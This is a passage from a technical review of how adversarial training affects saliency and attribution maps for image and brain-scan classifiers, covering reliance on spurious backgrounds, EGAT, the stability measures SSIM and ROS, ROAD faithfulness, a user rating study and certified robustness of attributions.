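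The synthetic scans were 32-by-32 images in three classes, A, B and C. Each class had one active region of its own, one shared with each of the other two classes, and three common to all classes. Every active pixel had the value 1 before the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct map for class A is its noiseless pattern minus the average pattern of the three classes. A region active only in A gets 2/3, a region shared by A and B gets 1/3, and a region active only in B gets −1/3. A common region gets 0 because it doesn't help tell the classes apart.

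McClure and colleagues scored each map by its correlation with this correct map. For a second score, they took an input from class A, computed the gradient for class B, and correlated it with the pattern for B minus the pattern for A. This tests whether the gradient shows how the input would have to change to go from class A to class B.

The tests compared linear classifiers, small neural networks with standard training, and networks trained on three-step PGD perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 1. They also covered SmoothGrad, the gradient multiplied by the input, and training with random noise of similar size. All the classifiers were perfectly accurate on the test images, but their attribution maps differed widely. When the active regions were in the same place for every participant, a simple classifier that compared each scan with the average for each class did best on the first score.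 When the regions shifted by up to one pixel between participants, adversarially trained networks did best on both scores. On the first score, a network without ReLU units slightly outperformed one with them, so the benefit did not depend on a nonlinear model.

The real scans came from more than 900 participants in the Human Connectome Project, who did seven kinds of task, including language, movement and gambling tasks. The researchers kept siblings together when they split the participants into training, validation and test sets. For adversarial training, they updated the perturbation and the weights together in four steps per batch and limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 95. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, would change each voxel by 0.1 standard deviations.

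| Classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comparison with class averages | 91.33% |
| Multinomial (linear) regression | 97.43% |
| Linear convolutional network, standard training | 95.66% |
| Linear convolutional network, adversarial training | 99.19% |
| Convolutional network, standard training | 98.39% |
| Convolutional network, random noise | 98.88% |
| Convolutional network, adversarial training | 98.07% |

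All the classifiers were close to the maximum clean accuracy. The three nonlinear networks did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the adversarially trained one had significantly higher map scores than every other method on both measures. Adversarial training also made the linear network significantly more accurate.

No one knows the correct map for a real brain, so McClure and colleagues estimated it for each participant by subtracting the participant's average scan across all tasks from the scan for one task. These estimates are noisy but reasonable for comparing methods.

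Even the exact synthetic map shows which regions of the data are informative, not which ones the network uses. A classifier could be accurate using only the region unique to each class, and a faithful attribution map would then omit the shared regions and score lower. Adversarial training may raise the scores partly by making the network use more of the informative regions. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate its budget on a few important features, so training against it favors spreading reliance across more features. This helps when every available feature belongs to the task, but it could also lead a network to use features that only happen to accompany the class.

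### When adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds

A feature is spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Water is a spurious feature for recognising ships, because a ship in a dry dock is still a ship. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studies how adversarial training affects reliance on spurious features, starting with linear regression. As with the margin of a linear classifier, the worst perturbation changes the prediction by ε times the dual norm of the weights.

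Suppose the correct rule uses one core feature, and a spurious feature equals it throughout the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) then make the same predictions on that data. Under an ℓ2 attack, the penalty norm is 1 for the first and 0.71 for the second. Under an ℓ1 attack, which limits the total size of the changes, the norms are 1 and 0.5. Training against either attack therefore favours using the spurious feature as well. An ℓ∞ attack limits each feature's change separately, so the norm is 1 for both sets of weights and sharing the weight gives no advantage.

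The result for ℓ∞ changes if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale. If it is always three times the core feature, the weights (0, ⅓) also predict perfectly, and their ℓ∞ penalty is a third as large. A given budget disturbs a large feature relatively little, so adversarial training favours it. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues likewise found that reliance on the spurious features rose with the budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks only when those features had a larger scale than the core ones. When the researchers disrupted the correlations in the test data, error rose more in models that used all the features than in models restricted to the core features.

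They then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on ImageNet, with five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞ budgets for each of two network sizes. They replaced the background of each ImageNet-9 image with one from another photograph, of either the same class or a random class, and measured the difference in accuracy between the two. This gap was larger than after standard training for nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. As a share of accuracy with same-class backgrounds, the gap was 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the one trained at the largest ℓ2 budget.

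Waterbirds is a dataset of artificial pictures in which 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. The researchers retrained only the final layer of each network and compared its accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger for the adversarially trained network than for the standard network in all ten ℓ2 cases and six of the ten ℓ∞ cases.

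Adversarially trained networks are generally less accurate, so Moayeri and colleagues also divided each network's accuracy on corrupted photographs and on ObjectNet by its ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The ratio was about the same for all the networks on noise, blur and similar corruptions, which affect object and background alike. The ratio was lower after adversarial training on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and surroundings. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation as well as the background, so the tests with replaced backgrounds are clearer evidence of reliance on the background.

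The linear model does not predict the drop in background reliance that ℓ∞ training produced in some wider networks. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the norms have different effects because background differences are small in scale when there are 1,000 closely related classes, but they did not measure that scale. Their analysis also assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate inputs and that training data is unlimited.

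Another experiment shows why a robust feature need not be relevant. The researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green, so that the tint partly predicted the class, and used standard training. With the tint still present in the test images, a stronger link between tint and class raised clean accuracy, and it raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much. The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than an attack with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can undo. Such a tint is robustly useful by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, although it is unrelated to what the picture shows.

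BlockMNIST cannot show whether adversarial training makes a network rely more on spurious features, because the dataset's null block is independent of the label. If a large bright patch usually appeared with one digit, adversarial training might make the network rely more on the patch. DiffROAR would not penalize this either, since keeping background pixels that predict the class also raises the retrained network's accuracy. A clear attribution map with a high DiffROAR score may therefore highlight a feature that no longer predicts the class in other settings.

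### Guiding the explanation during training

One response is to train the network for robustness and control its explanation at the same time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, do this with a method they call EGAT, which minimises

$$L_{cls} + 0.5\,L_{adv} + L_{egl} + L_{reg}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second keeps the predictions and Grad-CAM maps for a clean image close to those for its PGD-perturbed copy. The third penalises differences between the Grad-CAM map and a guide map meant to mark the parts of the image the network should use. The last trains the network on blends of two images from the same class and encourages small attributions.

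To avoid the cost of human annotation, Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image as the guide map. They argue that it captures contrast and object boundaries. But the copy also contains the background and gives a bright sky more weight than a dark bird, so it doesn't distinguish relevant features from spurious ones.

They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on two collections, each with four parts. VLCS combines photographs from four sources, and Terra Incognita contains animal pictures from cameras at four locations. Ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255) measured robustness. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability, in percentage points, after removing the regions that the map marks, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those regions remain, so lower is better. Some of the results were:

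| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 (VLCS) | Standard | 81.25% | 7.04% | 18.63 | 27.16 |
| | EGAT without guide | 82.15% | 55.23% | 23.49 | 25.22 |
| | EGAT | 83.61% | 52.19% | 16.40 | 34.19 |
| Location 46 (Terra Incognita) | Standard | 79.06% | 3.61% | 43.43 | 15.02 |
| | EGAT without guide | 79.48% | 42.82% | 37.73 | 33.12 |
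| | EGAT | 78.74% | 42.40% | 58.44 | 52.12 |
| Location 100 (Terra Incognita) | Standard | 92.34% | 12.13% | 54.50 | 26.32 |
| | EGAT without guide | 91.16% | 62.40% | 59.66 | 43.17 |
| | EGAT | 91.24% | 55.27% | 86.47 | 51.28 |

EGAT greatly improved robust accuracy with little change in clean accuracy, but the guide map contributed little to that gain. Robust accuracy was as high or higher without the map in six of the eight parts. Removing it also improved the explanation scores for sufficiency in six parts and for comprehensiveness in four. The map's best result was on Caltech101, another part of VLCS, where it raised comprehensiveness from 3.40 to 9.65 and improved sufficiency from 23.68 to 1.42.

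Like Insertion and Deletion, both explanation scores depend on the network's confidence, so they are unreliable for comparing networks trained in different ways. Chen and colleagues also did not compare EGAT with plain PGD training. Their version without the guide still included the terms that stabilise and shrink the maps, so the results cannot show how much those terms add to ordinary adversarial training.

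Networks trained on Caltech101 were more accurate on other datasets when human-labelled guide maps replaced the greyscale copies. Accuracy rose from 39.04% to 45.44% on SUN09 and from 46.59% to 56.80% on VOC2007. Adding heavy noise to the greyscale guides reduced accuracy to 37.42% on SUN09 and 40.96% on VOC2007. Using SmoothGrad as the attribution method with the greyscale guides also helped, giving 44.50% and 50.20%. Human guidance therefore seems useful when the surroundings change, but a direct test of background reliance would have to replace the backgrounds and keep the objects the same.

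## Stability of the maps and how people judge them

An attribution map is hard to rely on if it changes a great deal when the image barely changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested whether adversarial training makes maps more stable, and asked 65 graduate students to rate the maps. They trained three versions of each network. One had standard training and one had adversarial training with PGD. The third had adversarial training plus an added layer that smooths the feature maps, the grids of activations inside the network. They used a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer ResNet for ImageNette. The accuracies were:

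| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Clean | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Robust (PGD) | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Robust (PGD) | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| ImageNette | Clean | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Robust (PGD) | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |

Bhusal and colleagues trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 25/255, three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Yet their robust accuracy of 54.3% is higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured at 8/255. Bhusal and colleagues don't state the budget of the test attack, so it may have been smaller than the training budget.

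For ImageNette, the budget was only 1/255, but the PGD steps were 2/255. Steps that large push every pixel value to one end of its allowed range, so PGD never reaches the values in between. Clean accuracy still fell by 25.5 points, whereas Lunk and colleagues found almost no loss at small budgets. Since robust accuracy was also very low, this training probably worked badly, and the ImageNette results are weaker evidence about adversarial training in general.

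### Two measures of stability

The first measure compares maps under input noise. Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to an image, kept only the copies whose predicted class did not change, and compared the maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images.

The second measure, Relative Output Stability (ROS), comes from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. Earlier researchers had divided the change in the map by the change in the input. Agarwal and colleagues objected that a network may treat two similar inputs differently, in which case a good map should change. They therefore divided by the change in the logits z:

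$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'}\; \frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{min}\big)}$$

Here e(x) is the attribution map, and the division in the numerator is done feature by feature. The maximum runs over nearby inputs x′ with the same predicted class, and the small constant ε_min prevents division by zero. A high score means the map changed a lot while the logits changed little, so lower is better. Agarwal and colleagues tested the measure on three tables of personal data (credit, bail and income), not on images. SmoothGrad was the most stable of the methods they compared.

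### Stable predictions with unstable maps

Bhusal and colleagues use a one-layer network, f(x) = H(⟨w, x⟩), to explain why a map can change when the prediction hardly does. Its input gradient is H′(⟨w, x⟩)w. If the input moves from x to x′, the changes in the score and in the gradient obey

$$|f(x')-f(x)| \le \sup|H'|\;\|w\|\;\|x'-x\|, \qquad \|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\| \le \sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

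The first bound depends on the slope of H and the second on its curvature, so a limit on one does not limit the other. For example, H(s) = s + 0.01 sin(100s) is almost a straight line with tiny ripples. Between s = 0 and s = 0.031, the score rises by only 0.031, but the slope falls from 2 to 0, so the gradient map becomes zero. For integrated gradients, the corresponding bound also depends on the slope of H and the distance from the baseline.

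The one-layer model cannot show a map moving from one part of an image to another, because its gradient is always a multiple of w. A network with more units can do this. The function max(x₁, x₂), which a small ReLU network can compute exactly, has a score of 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). Its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second, so the whole attribution switches features while the output stays the same. (The bound does not cover this case, since ReLU functions have kinks where the second derivative doesn't exist.)

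Adversarial training limits how much the loss can rise within the budget, but it still allows such changes in the gradient. This does not imply that adversarial training makes maps less stable than standard training does.

### The measured changes

Under input noise, adversarial training made the maps more similar on all three datasets, and feature-map smoothing increased the similarity further, most clearly on ImageNette. Sparse maps may have an advantage here, because two mostly black maps agree over most of their area even if their few bright pixels differ. ROS moved in the other direction:

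| Dataset | Attribution map | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Input gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | Integrated gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Integrated gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | Input gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | Integrated gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

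These are averages over 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly. Adversarial training worsened ROS in all six comparisons. The change was 19% and 27% on Fashion-MNIST but less than 10% on the other datasets, and under 1% for integrated gradients on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates. They also print two values for integrated gradients in the smoothed CIFAR-10 network, 4.36 and 4.16, which differ by nearly as much as the effect of adversarial training in that row.

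Some of the increase in ROS may come from its formula, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Suppose noise changes a standard network's map by 30% and its logits by 0.6, which gives a ratio of 0.5. If the same noise changes an adversarially trained network's map by only 20% and its logits by 0.2, the ratio is 1, which is a worse score even though the map is more stable. Multiplying all logits by 0.7, which distorted the Deletion score in the earlier example, also raises ROS by 43%, more than any increase in the table. Nourelahi and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, so smaller logits are a plausible cause.

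ROS also measures each pixel's change relative to its original attribution. A pixel that goes from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as a 200% change, while one that goes from 1.00 to 1.05 counts as 5%. Adversarial training produces sparser maps, with more values near zero, where small changes produce large percentages. The results therefore don't show that a person comparing the maps would find those from adversarially trained models less stable.

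### Smoothing the feature maps

The smoothing layer blurs each channel of activations A with a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter 𝒢, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original activations:

$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}(A)\big)$$

Blurring removes sharp local variation, which should make the gradient change more gradually, though the unblurred copy of A can still carry fine detail. Bhusal and colleagues placed the layer after the network's first block. On CIFAR-10, placing it after the second or third block gave slightly worse ROS.

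Smoothing lowered ROS relative to plain adversarial training in every row of the table, but never below the value for standard training. For CIFAR-10 input gradients, it reversed only 0.01 of the 0.22 increase caused by adversarial training. Other filters gave inconsistent results. On ImageNette, mean and median filters improved on standard training, with values of 2.52 and 2.55 for the input gradient, but on Fashion-MNIST they made integrated gradients less stable than plain adversarial training did. The study did not include a standard network with a smoothing layer or a network with the learned mixing but no blur, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from blurring.

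### Faithfulness measured by ROAD

To check faithfulness, Bhusal and colleagues used remove-and-debias (ROAD), which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. It addresses a flaw in remove-and-retrain tests, in which the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. With C as the class, M as the mask of removed pixels and x′ as the altered image, Rong and colleagues split the information that x′ carries about the class into three terms:

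$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The first term is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would still add once x′ is known. If the tester fills the gaps with a recognisable grey, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second. ROAD fills each gap by interpolating from nearby pixels and adding a little noise, which hides the mask and makes the last two terms nearly cancel. Rong and colleagues found that skipping retraining then changed the results little and reduced computation by up to 99%.

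Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels first and averaged the resulting drop in the network's performance. A larger drop counts as more faithful:

| Dataset | Attribution map | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Input gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
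| | Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | Input gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training raised the score in three of the six comparisons, left it unchanged in one and slightly lowered it in the two on Fashion-MNIST. Comparing networks this way has a weakness, because a network that copes badly with interpolated pixels will have a large drop whichever pixels the tester removes. Removing random pixels from each network's input images would have measured this effect. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that ROAD also favours blurry maps. If feature-map smoothing makes the maps blurrier, this bias could explain part of its gain on ImageNette.

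### Ratings by 65 students

The students were in master's or doctoral programmes and had at least a year of experience in computer vision. For each of ten Fashion-MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images, they saw an input-gradient map from each of the three networks, in random order and without knowing which network was which. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification. At the end they compared the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

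| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Students often called the maps from standard training too noisy and those from adversarial training sharp but incomplete. They clearly preferred the adversarially trained maps, but smoothing raised trust by only 0.06, with standard deviations of about 1. Bhusal and colleagues report a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the smoothing difference, which is surprisingly small, and ratings from the same student are not independent.

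Students' trust in a map is also not evidence that the map or the classification is correct. They trusted the adversarially trained networks more, yet these networks misclassified about twice as many clean images (19.5% compared with 9.1% on CIFAR-10). The students could see the object in the picture but had no information about what the network had used, so they could judge only whether a map looked like a sensible reason for the classification, as the radiologists did in Han and colleagues' study. A more informative study would test whether people can use the maps to predict how the network responds when part of an image is missing, or to spot its mistakes.

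### Attacks on attribution maps

Random noise is a milder test of stability than an attack that searches for a small perturbation that keeps the predicted class but changes the map as much as possible. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, ran such an attack on two small MNIST networks and measured how many of the top quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter. The overlap was 57.3% after standard training and 58.5% after adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations, compared with 25% by chance. The adversarially trained network's maps looked good but were barely harder to manipulate.

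Training can target the maps directly. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) trains networks for stable integrated gradients. One version of its objective, as *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) gives it, is

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|\tilde x - x\|\le\varepsilon} \big\|IG(x,\tilde x)\big\|_1$$

where IG(x, x̃) contains the integrated gradients along the line between the clean and the altered image. These attributions add up to the change in the output, so the sum of their absolute values is at least as large as that change. Penalising it therefore stabilises predictions as well as maps. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) compares this method with PGD training and with a newer regulariser, on Fashion-MNIST and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs:

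| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Overlap of top pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 90.86% | 0.01% | 39.01% |
| | Adversarial, PGD | 85.73% | 73.01% | 46.12% |
| | Robust Attribution Regularization | 85.44% | 70.26% | 72.08% |
| | Newer regulariser | 85.45% | 71.61% | 81.50% |
| GTSRB | Standard | 98.57% | 21.05% | 54.16% |
| | Adversarial, PGD | 97.59% | 83.24% | 68.85% |
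| | Robust Attribution Regularization | 95.68% | 77.12% | 74.04% |
| | Newer regulariser | 97.57% | 82.33% | 77.15% |

On Fashion-MNIST, most of the gain in map stability came from training on the maps, with almost no further loss of clean accuracy. On another dataset in the same comparison, ordinary adversarial training alone raised the overlap from 38.22% to 80.84%, so the MNIST result of Levine and colleagues does not hold for every dataset.

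These figures come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack might do more damage. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) points out that such training gives no guarantee against perturbations that weren't used in it. Levine and colleagues offer a guarantee using a variant of SmoothGrad. For each of several thousand noisy copies of an image, they mark the highest-scoring pixels with 1 and the rest with 0, then average the marks. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation four times the length of the attack. If the 60th-highest average is 0.90 and the 140th-highest is below 0.78, then at least 60 of the top 100 pixels stay in the top 100 under any attack of that length, apart from a small sampling error.

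### Disagreement over the right measure

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured the worst-case change in a map's direction. They scale both maps to length 1, so that shorter gradients and smaller logits don't distort the comparison of the maps, and subtract a penalty when the log-probabilities change:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\; \left\|\frac{e(x)}{\|e(x)\|}-\frac{e(x')}{\|e(x')\|}\right\| \;-\; \gamma\,\|l(x)-l(x')\|$$

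For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNette, the score was 0.61 after standard training and 0.21 after training that added an adversarial loss to the clean loss. Without the penalty, these scores would correspond to angles of about 36 and 12 degrees between the maps. Clean accuracy was 77% and 78%, respectively. Bhusal and colleagues had found slightly worse output-side stability on the same dataset, but their networks, training and attacks also differed, so the measure may not be the only reason for the different results.

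Other methods did better than adversarial training on this score. A direct penalty on the gradient lowered it to 0.11 and raised accuracy to 84%, and training with a larger learning rate gave 0.10 and 83%. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that large learning rates steer training towards solutions with less curvature. In vision transformers, the benefit often did not extend to maps based on attention weights. Another method, which replaced the ReLU units after training, lowered the score to 0.00 but also reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes.

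In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to separate the stability of an attribution method from the robustness of the network. They use a generative network to produce inputs with nearly the same logit for the predicted class, and compare maps only between those inputs. Unlike earlier measures, theirs ranked attribution methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks. It is less suitable for comparing training methods, because it uses the plain distance between maps, which shrinks when gradients become smaller. In their tests, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest faithfulness score, while integrated gradients was less stable but more faithful.

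Some researchers use "stability" for a different property. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines an explanation as a set of selected features and calls it stable if adding a few more features rarely changes the prediction. In one example, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same parts of an image, but their explanations had very different stability rates. A person could not have seen this difference by comparing the two pictures.
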